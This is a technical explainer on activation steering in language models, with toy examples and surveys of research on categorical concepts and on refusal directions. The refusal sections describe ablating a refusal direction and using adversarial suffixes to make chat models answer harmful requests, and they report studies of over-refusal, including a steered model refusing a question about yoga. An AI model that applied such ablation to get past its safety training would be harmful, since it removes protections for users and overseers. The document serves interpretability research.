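# Steering language models along concepts with many categories

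## How steering works and what a choice among many values adds

Steering, or activation steering, changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside it while it runs, without retraining the model or rewriting the prompt. A researcher picks a place in the network, changes the values that pass through it, and lets the model continue generating. The method takes little compute and also serves as an experiment. If the text changes after someone alters one internal quantity, that is evidence about what the quantity does.

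Much of the early work dealt with binary concepts, which have two states. For example, a review is positive or negative, and a chatbot refuses or complies. A single vector is often enough to push the model from one state to the other. Categorical concepts (some papers say "multinomial"), such as animals, countries, weekdays and emotions, have more than two values. Some also have an inner structure. For example, birds are a subcategory of animals, and a penguin is an instance of a bird. Researchers disagree about what shape a categorical concept has inside a model, and about how to steer to one value or across the whole range.

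### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds an activation for the token, a vector of up to several thousand numbers. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) write out the standard arithmetic in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned entry in a lookup table. Each layer computes one term from the surrounding tokens (attention) and another from the token's own vector (the feed-forward part), then adds both to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalises the sum to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities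 for the next token.

Steering usually modifies this running sum. A vector added at layer 10 is still in the sum at layer 30, along with whatever the layers in between computed from it.

### Difference in means

The commonest recipe for a steering vector needs two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without. The researcher runs the model on both, records an activation for each text at a chosen layer, averages within each set and subtracts:

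v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the mean activation on texts with the concept and μ₋ the mean on texts without it. To see why this should isolate anything, take pairs of film reviews that differ only in whether the writer liked the film, and suppose that the two activations for pair i are

xᵢ⁺ = cᵢ + s + noise  and  xᵢ⁻ = cᵢ + noise

where cᵢ is everything the two reviews share (topic, length, grammar) and s is the contribution of positive sentiment. Subtracting within the pair removes cᵢ. Averaging over many pairs shrinks the noise, and what remains is close to s. The mean of the paired differences equals the difference of the two means, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, so the recipe also works on unpaired texts, provided that both sets have the same mix of everything else. If the positive reviews are mostly of comedies, v will point partly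 towards comedy.

In an invented example with two-dimensional activations, three positive reviews have activations (5, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 5), with mean (4, 5), and three negative reviews have activations (0, 2), (2, 0) and (1, 1), with mean (1, 1). Then v = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector along it is r = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation x onto r, the dot product x·r, measures how positive a review is. It is between 6.2 and 6.6 for the positive reviews and between 1.2 and 1.6 for the negative ones.

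Real activations are messier, but sentiment behaves roughly like this. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used five methods to look for a sentiment direction in one-line film reviews, made by filling adjectives and verbs into a template. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference in means had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction found by logistic regression and 0.87 with a direction tuned for its effect on the model's output, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. In the larger model Pythia-1.4b, they took the part of the activation along the difference in means and swapped it between positive and negative texts. This shifted the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers by 74% on template reviews but only 28% on sentences from real reviews.

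The data used to build a vector partly predict how well it will steer. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) compute a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two sets, which is about 9.4 in the toy example. Across six models and 38 datasets on persona, truthfulness and safety, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with steerability, meaning how steeply the preference for the desired answer rises with steering strength. The datasets were all multiple choice, and the correlation doesn't establish that the separation between the sets makes steering work. Still, it suggests that categorical concepts may be harder to steer, because the set without the concept may be a mixture of other values.

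### Adding a direction and removing it

With a vector in hand there are two standard interventions. Addition moves the activation along the vector:

x′ = x + αv

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

x′ = x − (x·r)r

Here r must have unit length, or the formula subtracts the wrong amount. A new negative review with activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2 onto r. Addition with α = 1 moves the activation to (5, 5), with a projection of 7, beyond the positive reviews. Ablation moves it to (0.8, −0.6), with a projection of 0.

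Adding the direction tests whether it is enough on its own to produce the behaviour, while ablating it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. One test can succeed when the other fails. A large enough addition may make a model write cheerful prose even if the model normally does so through a different mechanism, and a model that stores the same information in two places may behave the same after losing one of them. When both tests succeed, as they do for refusal in many chat models, the case for a single direction is strong.

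Tigges and colleagues tested both addition and ablation on sentiment. They added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction while a model continued an enthusiastic opening to a film review. The completions grew steadily more hostile but stayed mostly coherent. For ablation, they took sentences that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly and removed a sentiment direction from every token at every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, and the logit difference between the answers fell by 71%. Removing random directions changed each figure by less than 1%. Guessing between two answers gives about 50% accuracy, so ablation removed most of the model's ability to classify these sentences.

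The ablation formula assumes that a projection of 0 is neutral, which is not true in the toy example. Negative reviews have projections near 1.4 and positive ones near 6.4, so neutral would be about 3.9. Setting the projection to 0 therefore makes an activation look more negative than any of the negative reviews. One fix is to set it to an average value instead. The choice of reference point matters much more for categorical concepts than for a single direction, where it seems a technicality.

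Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that when a steering vector is added with strength α, the error in next-token prediction grows with the square of α near α = 0, so any steering makes the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. They found the same U-shaped curve in real language models. In practice, users therefore need to find a strength at which the concept appears and the text is still coherent.

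A direction can pass both tests without capturing all of its concept, even one as simple as sentiment. For *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) described 221 events in positive and negative versions, each in four tones and for four audiences, 3,536 texts in all. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the positive-minus-negative difference pointed in nearly the same direction whichever set of texts it was averaged over, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975. But when they applied the removal formula to the difference for each individual pair, 83% to 91% of its length remained, so the stable average described individual pairs rather poorly. Much of the remainder presumably comes from the wording of the particular event, but part of it varied systematically with tone and audience.

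### The linear representation hypothesis

These methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, a concept's strength is the length of the activation's projection onto its direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) calls the linear representation hypothesis the core of most steering methods.

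*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's modern history to 2013, when Mikolov and co-workers found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The regularity was inconsistent from the start. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic restated the idea for the inside of neural networks in 2022. By the survey's count, 2 new papers used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" that year, and 447 did in 2025.

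People state the hypothesis in different forms. The strong form says that every feature is a direction, which is false if the evidence that models represent weekdays in a circle holds up. The weak form says that some features are directions, and no counterexample can refute it, because one can always reply that the feature in question was not one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. They also separate two questions that the literature conflates: whether a linear readout can recover a feature from an activation, which a classifier can settle, and whether the model uses that representation when it produces its output, which takes an intervention to settle.

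How well a linear classifier can read information from a model can depend heavily on the categories it is trained to detect. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers were 62% to 75% accurate at detecting whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% accurate when the labels were "my piece" and "your piece". The model did represent the information linearly, but under labels that the researchers had not thought of at first. A search for mammals, birds and fish inside a model could fail for the same reason, because the model may divide animals differently.

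The proofs that training favours linear structure cover only the final layer, while most experiments find the cleanest directions and the most effective steering in the middle layers. The survey lists this gap between theory and practice as an open problem.

A concept with many values has no single pair of opposites, so the hypothesis needs restating. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), a paper about image models, gives a version that requires one fixed vector for each pair of values. For example, the direction of the vector from "three" to "four" must be right for every picture, whatever else is in it. This is stricter than separability, because a linear classifier may tell the values apart perfectly in a model where no fixed displacement turns one into another.

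### Candidate shapes for a concept

If a categorical concept is not a single direction, it might take several other forms. The definitions below largely follow *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for steering with such concepts.

| Shape | Points it contains | What a method must find |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | αv, for any number α | one vector v |
| Linear subspace | Lq, for any list q of k numbers | k independent directions, the columns of L |
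| Affine subspace | Lq + b, for any list q of k numbers | k directions and an offset b |
| Polytope | all weighted averages of a finite set of corners | the corners |
| Manifold | a curve or surface that may bend | the curve or surface itself |
| Gaussian region | a cloud around a centre μ, wider in some directions than in others | μ, the main directions of spread, and the noise |

The number k is the rank. A linear subspace passes through the origin, the point where every number in the activation is zero. An affine subspace is a linear subspace that has been shifted, so it need not pass through the origin.

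Suppose the centroids (mean activations) of three subcategories' examples are (5, 0, 10) for mammals, (−3, 4, 10) for birds and (−3, −4, 10) for fish. They differ only in the first two coordinates, so an affine subspace of rank 2 whose offset has a third coordinate of 10 can contain all three. A linear subspace would need rank 3 to contain them, and it would then also include points with every other third coordinate, some of which have nothing to do with animals. The offset is usually the concept's mean activation.

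An affine subspace extends without limit, and most of it is far from any activation the model produces, whereas a polytope is bounded. A polytope whose corners are affinely independent, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron, is a simplex. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) proposes polytopes as the general form of categorical concepts. A manifold suits ordered values, such as weekdays or years, because a curved path from one value to the next may stay closer to real activations than a straight one.

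*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) models activation space as thousands of Gaussian regions, and its steering method usefully distinguishes locations from displacements. A region's centroid μ is a location, so the method steers towards it by moving the activation part of the way there, x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ. At α = 1, the centroid completely replaces the original activation. A direction within a region is a displacement, so the method adds it to the activation like a steering vector. Adding a centroid in the same way would move the activation somewhere other than the centroid, by an amount that depends on where the origin is.

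A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also provides directions for steering, but finds them without labelled examples. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few vectors from a very large dictionary. Its encoder computes z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and training keeps most of z at zero. Its decoder rebuilds h by multiplying z by a second matrix, whose columns are the dictionary vectors. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) treats each column as a possible steering vector. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which steered the model's text towards the bridge when researchers increased its value. The drawback for categorical concepts, as Shafran and colleagues object, is that a concept with several dimensions ends up spread over many dictionary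 entries, and nothing in the dictionary relates them to one another.

### Three values and one direction

An idealised example, simpler than any real model, shows what goes wrong when steering uses a single direction for a concept with three values.

Suppose that the model picks a value by a linear readout: each value k has a weight vector wₖ, its score for an activation x is wₖ·x, and the highest score wins. Now steer by adding αv. The score becomes

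wₖ·(x + αv) = wₖ·x + α(wₖ·v)

which, plotted against α, is a straight line. The starting activation sets its height at α = 0, and its slope is wₖ·v. With K values there are K lines, and the value chosen at each strength is the one whose line is on top. Far to the right that is the line with the largest slope, and far to the left the one with the smallest, regardless of where they began. (If two lines tie for the extreme slope, the higher one wins.) Any other value is on top over a bounded range of α or not at all.

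Take the three animal centroids again and let each serve as its own weight vector. The third coordinate adds the same amount to every score, so one can drop it and work with mammal (5, 0), bird (−3, 4) and fish (−3, −4). All three lie at distance 5 from the origin, which means that the highest score belongs to the nearest corner of the triangle. The difference in means between birds and fish is v = (0, 8), with slopes of 32 for bird, −32 for fish and 0 for mammal. Start from an activation slightly on the mammal side, at (1, 0):

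| Value | Score at strength α | Wins when |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal | 5 | α lies between −0.25 and 0.25 |
| Bird | −3 + 32α | α is above 0.25 |
| Fish | −3 − 32α | α is below −0.25 |

Steering from this starting point can produce all three values, but it produces mammal only for a narrow range of α. If the starting point is (−1, 0) instead, the mammal score is −5 for every α, while the other two scores are 3 + 32α and 3 − 32α. The higher of those two is never below 3, so no strength of steering along v will produce a mammal.

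A different vector, v = (8, 0), points from the midpoint of bird and fish towards mammal, and gives mammal from any starting point when α is large and positive. But bird and fish now share the lowest slope, so when α is large and negative, steering has no influence on which of the two results.

Some values may be unreachable with any steering vector. If the weight vector of a fourth value, such as reptile, lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, its score is a weighted average of their scores, so it can never exceed the largest of them. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) finds this uncommon in the output layers of language models. In a high-dimensional space, there is enough room for every value's weight vector to be at a corner.

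In the triangle, two directions are enough to reach every corner from every starting point. More generally, K − 1 differences lead from one of K centroids, μ₁, to the others. Any remaining difference is a combination of these, because μᵢ − μⱼ = (μᵢ − μ₁) − (μⱼ − μ₁). If the centroids are in general position, meaning that none of the K − 1 differences is a combination of the rest, the differences span exactly K − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two values, a plane for three and 49 dimensions for fifty animals. This is an upper limit, because centroids that line up span fewer dimensions. Seven weekdays on a flat circle, for example, would span two instead of six.

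Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a result similar to the straight-line argument for single tokens, in a simplified model with a linear readout. As α grows, the tokens with the most extreme slopes steadily gain or lose probability, while every other token's probability rises to a peak at one particular strength and then falls. In a real transformer, the final normalisation bends the lines because it keeps the size of the activation fixed at any steering strength. At very large α the scores stop changing and depend only on v, so the prompt no longer has any effect. Peaks still occurred when the researchers steered real models towards "evil". Most of the tokens they tracked rose and then fell in probability, while a few kept rising.

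In the same experiments, the probability that the output showed the concept at all mostly climbed in a smooth S-shape, so steering worked by that measure. Coverage was narrow, though, because the probability became concentrated on a handful of words. For a binary concept such as cheerfulness, this hardly matters as long as the text stays readable, since any cheerful word will do. For animals, it means the text is always about the same few. Appapogu and colleagues report that when they added a single direction in the usual way, the outputs often collapsed onto a small set of instances. The straight-line argument would predict this collapse, but they did not test whether it explains the cause.

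### One vector per value

One direction is too few for a categorical concept, but nothing so far shows that the concept needs a subspace, a polytope or a manifold. The obvious remedy is to use one direction per value. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) does this for languages, computing each steering vector as the mean activation for that language minus the mean over all the other languages in the study. For cases with no natural opposite, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes subtracting the mean of the whole dataset instead. When the groups are of equal size, both methods give the same direction, but the first gives a vector K/(K − 1) times as long. In the triangle, the one-against-the-rest vectors are (8, 0) for mammal, (−4, 6) for bird and (−4, −6) for fish, and steering strongly along any of them produces the intended value.

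So K separate vectors can steer a model to K values, which may be enough for someone who wants it to write in Hungarian. The argument for a joint geometry is that it captures something a list of vectors leaves out.

Coverage is one thing that a choice among many values adds. Appapogu and colleagues ask that a representation be complete, so that points drawn from it yield the full range of animals, and exclusive, so that they yield nothing else. A list of vectors covers only the animals on the list, and any dataset will lack some animals. A method that has found the right region should still produce a few of the missing ones, whereas a separate vector for the pangolin requires examples about pangolins.

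Movement between values is less straightforward. In the triangle, the point halfway between the mammal and bird corners scores 5 for each and −11 for fish, so the readout is split evenly between mammal and bird and effectively rules out fish. Only experiments can show whether a real model at that point writes about bats, writes about mammals half the time, or writes nonsense. Which values a path mixes also depends on the shape. In a simplex, an edge joins every pair of corners, and a path along it mixes only those two values. This can fail when there are more values than dimensions. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) notes that in three dimensions, no polytope with five or more corners has an edge between every pair. Some straight paths then cut through the interior, where the same point is also a blend of other values.

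A list of K centroids differs from a geometry less than it sounds, because the centroids and their blends already form a polytope. A geometry adds a claim about the points between and beyond the centroids, which one can test by steering to those points and reading what the model writes.

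## Refusal as a behaviour one direction can control

Companies train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one vector per model that passed both the addition test and the ablation test. Refusal then became the standard example of single-direction steering.

In "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction", Arditi et al. studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean activation on 128 harmful ones. This gives a different vector at each layer and token position, so they kept the one that performed best on separate validation prompts.

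The addition test used 100 harmless instructions that the models normally answer. The models refused them when the vector was added. Gemma 7B, asked for three benefits of yoga, replied that it could not give any because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The ablation test used 100 harmful instructions that the models normally refuse, and refusal rates fell sharply when the direction was removed. So the direction was enough to produce refusal, and refusal largely depended on it.

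Ablation had few side effects. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Accuracy on it fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover stereotypes, misinformation and conspiracies, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss.

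Adversarial suffixes provide some evidence that the refusal direction matters even when no one is steering the model. These suffixes are strings of apparent gibberish that stop a model refusing when added to a request. In Qwen 1.8B, one such suffix reduced the activation's similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. This evidence is limited to one suffix in one small model.

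It is less clear what the direction represents. The two sets of prompts differed in whether the request was harmful, and the model refused because of that difference. The direction may therefore represent harm or danger, which then leads the model to refuse. The yoga reply fits this reading, since the model gave a danger as its reason. Arditi and colleagues leave the question open. They describe their work as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to find the best direction, and warn that it may not carry over to untested models. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested one reasoning model in *Beyond a Single Direction* and found that the reasoning it wrote before answering weakened a single direction's control over refusal.

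### Cones of refusal directions

A difference in means produces only one vector, even if others would work equally well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, therefore searched for refusal directions by optimisation. They started from a random vector and adjusted it towards three goals: adding more of it should make refusal steadily more likely, ablating it should stop refusals, and ablating it should leave replies to harmless requests unchanged.

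In seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the vectors they found did at least as well as the difference in means on most measures. Adding them induced refusal slightly more reliably in most models, and ablating them did about 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average. At any given rate of over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests), models steered with these vectors also refused more of the harmful requests. The difference in means is thus a convenient estimate of a refusal direction, but not the best one.

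Next they searched for whole regions of directions. Take N vectors b₁, …, b_N of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The cone they span contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

In two dimensions the cone is a quarter of the plane, and in three it is shaped like the corner of a room. The search looks for a cone in which every direction controls refusal on its own. The coefficients can't be negative, because −b₁ would push the model away from refusing. This restriction distinguishes a cone from a linear subspace, which contains the opposite of each of its vectors.

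Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They checked each cone by sampling 256 random directions from it. As the number of dimensions rose, more of these directions had little effect, and in Gemma 2 2B performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models supported larger cones. One plausible reason is that larger models have larger activations, with 1,536 numbers in the smallest of these models and 5,120 in the largest.

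### Why right angles do not guarantee independence

Orthogonal refusal directions could belong to separate mechanisms, or they could be several ways of influencing the same one. It is tempting to infer separate mechanisms from the right angles alone. If r and v are unit vectors with r·v = 0, then ablating v leaves the projection onto r unchanged:

r·(x − (x·v)v) = r·x − (x·v)(r·v) = r·x

This holds only at the point of the ablation. Later layers compute new terms from the altered activation, and those terms may point along r. Suppose that x·v = 4 and x·r = 1, and that the next layer adds (x·v)r to the residual stream. Without ablation, the projection onto r rises to 1 + 4 = 5. Ablating v first sets x·v to 0, so the layer adds nothing and the projection stays at 1. The ablation therefore removes four fifths of the later projection onto r, even though v and r are orthogonal.

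Similarly, in Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means, but ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore defined a condition stricter than orthogonality. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer considered. This comparison of runs with and without ablation covers each of those layers, so it also includes indirect effects.

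They then penalised violations of this condition during the search and still found several refusal directions. Each further direction had a weaker effect than the last, but still a much stronger one than random vectors. Ablating several of them together suppressed more refusals than ablating one, though each added direction contributed less. Combining differences in means from several layers brought no such gain. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

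That conclusion seems stronger than the evidence. Their condition shows that two directions don't disturb each other, but a single component later in the model could still read both. They also optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Counting the directions that control needs

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) studies how few directions are enough to control refusal. It defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the dimension of the smallest subspace that reliably controls it. Control means both producing the behaviour by addition and suppressing it by ablation.

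Let S(k) be the success rate of steering with a k-dimensional subspace. A reply counts as a success only if the behaviour changes as intended and the text stays coherent. The behaviour has steering dimensionality t if it meets two conditions, for addition and for ablation alike:

- Before t, more dimensions help or at least do no harm: S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t.
- From t onwards, more dimensions bring almost nothing: S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t.

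With addition, the first condition is easy to meet if the larger subspace contains the smaller one. The researcher can set the new direction's strength to zero, so the result shouldn't get worse, apart from noise in choosing the strengths. Ablation lacks this safeguard because each extra direction ablated removes more of the activation, possibly including something the model needs to write coherently.

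Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of refusal. For safety refusal, the kind that Arditi and colleagues studied, they again contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones. Refusal in general contexts is unrelated to harm. For example, a model might decline to compare nuclear fission with fusion because an instruction tells it to refuse everything. For this kind, each pair contained a refusing reply and a helpful reply to the same harmless question. They used 200 pairs for each kind, subtracted the activations within each pair, and stacked the differences as the rows of a matrix.

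Three methods turned this matrix into subspaces with k = 1, 2, 3 and 5:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average row, then takes the k directions along which the rows vary most.
- Singular value decomposition (SVD) takes the k dominant directions of the rows without subtracting the average.
- K-means sorts the rows into k clusters and uses the centroid of each. With k = 1 this is the difference in means.

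PCA and SVD can give very different directions. For the four invented differences (5, 1), (5, −1), (5, 2) and (5, −2), SVD returns (1, 0) because all four share a large first coordinate. PCA first subtracts the average, (5, 0), which removes what the pairs have in common and leaves only the second coordinates, so its first direction is (0, 1).

Wang and colleagues experimented on two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They tested addition on 50 harmless questions and ablation on 50 examples in each of four settings: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful ones, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything. They sampled three replies per example, and another language model judged whether each reply was coherent and whether it was a refusal.

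Safety refusal could be steered with a single direction. Success at inducing refusal was already near its maximum with one direction, and ablating one direction was enough to suppress refusal of harmful requests, with or without the safety instruction. In Qwen, K-means, SVD and PCA all found subspaces that worked. In Llama, only K-means and SVD did, perhaps because PCA had subtracted the average difference.

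For refusal in general contexts, even five dimensions did not give reliable control. In Llama, addition with K-means improved up to about three dimensions and then levelled off, while ablation failed in all four settings. In Qwen, ablation changed whether the model refused but also damaged the text, so a large part of the apparent effect did not count as success. Ablating the subspaces for safety refusal also barely reduced refusals on general instructions. This suggests that refusals that read alike can depend on different parts of the activation.

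These three methods, applied to these 200 pairs, found no subspace of five dimensions or fewer that worked, but this does not prove that general refusal needs six or more. The two contrasts also take their activations from different points. For safety refusal, the activations come from prompts that the model has not yet answered, whereas for general refusal they come from the end of a finished reply. The general refusal contrast may therefore capture what a completed refusal looks like rather than what makes the model start one. A fairer comparison would take the activations for both kinds of refusal from the same point.

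The sample is also only 50 examples, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Drawing three replies per example reduces the randomness of individual replies but doesn't add new requests. Small gains from a second or third direction could go unnoticed, and the definition sets no threshold below which a gain counts as none. The result for safety refusal is easier to trust because it agrees with what Arditi and colleagues saw in 13 models.

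Other studies also find differences between types of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different types. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that it takes more components to explain the variance in over-refusals than in refusals of harmful requests.

### Why one direction suffices and many work

Wang and colleagues' finding that safety refusal is one-dimensional is compatible with Wollschläger and colleagues' finding of a five-dimensional cone of refusal directions, because the two use "dimension" differently. Steering dimensionality is the number of directions a researcher must use together to gain control, while the dimension of a cone describes the range of directions that each work alone.

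A model with a single mechanism for refusal can have a whole cone of working directions. Suppose, again in an idealised case, that activations have two coordinates and the model refuses whenever the first one exceeds 3. The second coordinate has no effect on refusal. A harmful request has the activation (4, 0) and a harmless one (1, 0). Now try the vectors u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), which are orthogonal:

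| Intervention | Result with u | Result with v | First coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 times the vector to (1, 0) | (4, 3) | (4, −3) | 4, so the model refuses |
| Ablate the vector's direction from (4, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, 2) | 2, so the model complies |

Both vectors pass both tests, and so does any combination of u and v with non-negative coefficients that meets the same strength. Adding such a combination works because its first coordinate is positive. Ablation is a little different, since a combination such as u + v = (2, 0) lies along the first coordinate and removes all of it. The difference u − v = (0, 2) does nothing, so the working directions form a cone rather than the entire plane.

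The toy model also shows why combined ablation is weak evidence for several mechanisms. Ablating u or v alone leaves a first coordinate of 2, while ablating both leaves 0, even though the model checks only one number. If one unit vector w determines refusal, the squared cosines between w and any set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1. Two directions that share w equally each have a cosine of about 0.71 with it, while five each have about 0.45. Each direction would therefore have a weaker effect as a cone gains dimensions, which is roughly what Wollschläger and colleagues saw. One mechanism could produce much of the same evidence, although this doesn't rule out several.

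Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a related argument for steering vectors in general. For small changes, adding αv to an activation shifts the model's output scores by about αJv, where J is the matrix of the scores' rates of change. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and so v and v + v₀ have the same effect despite pointing in different directions. In the toy model, (0, 1) is such a vector. One complication is that J changes from prompt to prompt, so a v₀ that makes no difference on one prompt may make some on another.

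Their experiments covered formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, not refusal. They added random orthogonal vectors to a steering vector and compared the outputs using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The average d was 0.12 in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model, and effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. But two vectors that both barely affect a trait would also pass this test. In Llama, two sentiment vectors more than 120 degrees apart counted as equivalent, which could mean that many directions work or that neither vector did much. The experiment is therefore weaker support for the general point than the algebra.

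For a categorical concept the minimum itself may be higher, as in the earlier triangle of mammal, bird and fish, which needed two directions.

### Which parts of the model carry the effect

If different vectors produce refusal through the same components, that would favour the one-mechanism reading. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how refusal vectors act inside Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They treated each model as a network of connections between its attention heads and feed-forward parts, and ran it on the same text with and without steering. For each connection, they estimated how much replacing the unsteered signal with the steered one would move the model towards its steered reply. They averaged these estimates over the points in a reply where the most likely next word differed between the two runs.

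Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect, measured by the model's preference between the steered and unsteered next words. The remaining connections alone recovered almost none of it.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis in Gemma and Llama with two trained vectors, one trained on replies that showed the desired behaviour and the other on pairs of desired and undesired replies. The cosine similarities between these vectors and the difference in means were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the sets of connections overlapped by about 90% or more. Connections found for one vector also carried most of the effect of another, whereas random sets twice as large carried less than 10%. So at least these three vectors, added at the same layer, work through the same mechanism. Cheng and colleagues did not test the representationally independent directions of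 Wollschläger and colleagues, which might behave differently.

They also froze either an attention head's scores, which determine how much it takes from each earlier token, or its values, which are the content it takes, at their unsteered state during steering. Freezing the scores reduced steering performance by only 8.83% on average, while freezing the values reduced it by 64%. Cancelling the vector's direct input to the feed-forward parts reduced it by about 45%. (These losses overlap, so they don't add up to 100%.) A refusal vector thus works mainly by changing the content that heads pass on and the input to the feed-forward parts, with little change in how much heads take from each token. The adversarial suffix that Arditi and colleagues examined worked differently, by shifting the attention of important heads from the harmful instruction to the suffix.

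Following a vector through individual attention heads can make it easier to interpret. Cheng and colleagues multiplied each vector by a head's value weights and looked up which words the result favoured. One head in Gemma turned all three vectors into words related to "forbidden". One of the trained vectors favoured only unrelated fragments in its raw form, but several heads turned it into recognisable words about refusal or harm. The study covers only one steering layer in each model and does not look closely at the feed-forward parts, which evidently produce much of the steering effect.

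Cheng and colleagues could set 85% to 96% of the numbers in a refusal vector to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of the steering effect. The numbers that mattered most overlapped across the three vectors more often than chance would predict. A low cosine similarity between two steering vectors is therefore poor evidence that they work differently, because they may differ mainly in numbers that hardly affect the output.

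## Different kinds of refusal

So far, refusal has been binary, meaning the model either answers or declines. It can also be a categorical concept with types of refusal as its values, because models decline for several reasons and a good reply depends on the reason. If a user forgot to name a country, for example, the model should ask which one they meant, but a clarifying question is the wrong reply to someone planning a crime.

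| Kind of refusal | Example of a request that triggers it |
|---|---|
| Unsafe content | A blog post presenting global warming as an international conspiracy |
| Missing capability | What a Lady Gaga song sounds like, put to a text-only model |
| Incomplete or unanswerable question | A list of all provinces and territories, with no country named |
| Over-refusal | Help with recovering cryptocurrency misplaced in one's own wallet |

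Unlike the other kinds of refusal, over-refusal is a mistake. If the kinds have separate directions, steering might control which kind of refusal a model gives, and perhaps reduce over-refusal without affecting the others.

### Eleven refusal directions

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues built 11 sets of prompts from the public datasets WildGuardMix, SORRY-Bench, CoCoNot and XSTest. Six sets concern unsafe or inappropriate requests. Two concern missing capabilities, and one of these contains "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person with feelings and a body. Two contain incomplete or indeterminate questions, and the last is for over-refusal. For each set, they took the difference in means between 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. They used chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

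In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest was −0.06, between incomplete questions and over-refusal, and the highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model can't fulfil or can't understand. Chance variation in the choice of prompts doesn't explain the differences, because directions computed from different prompts of the same kind had average similarities above 0.95.

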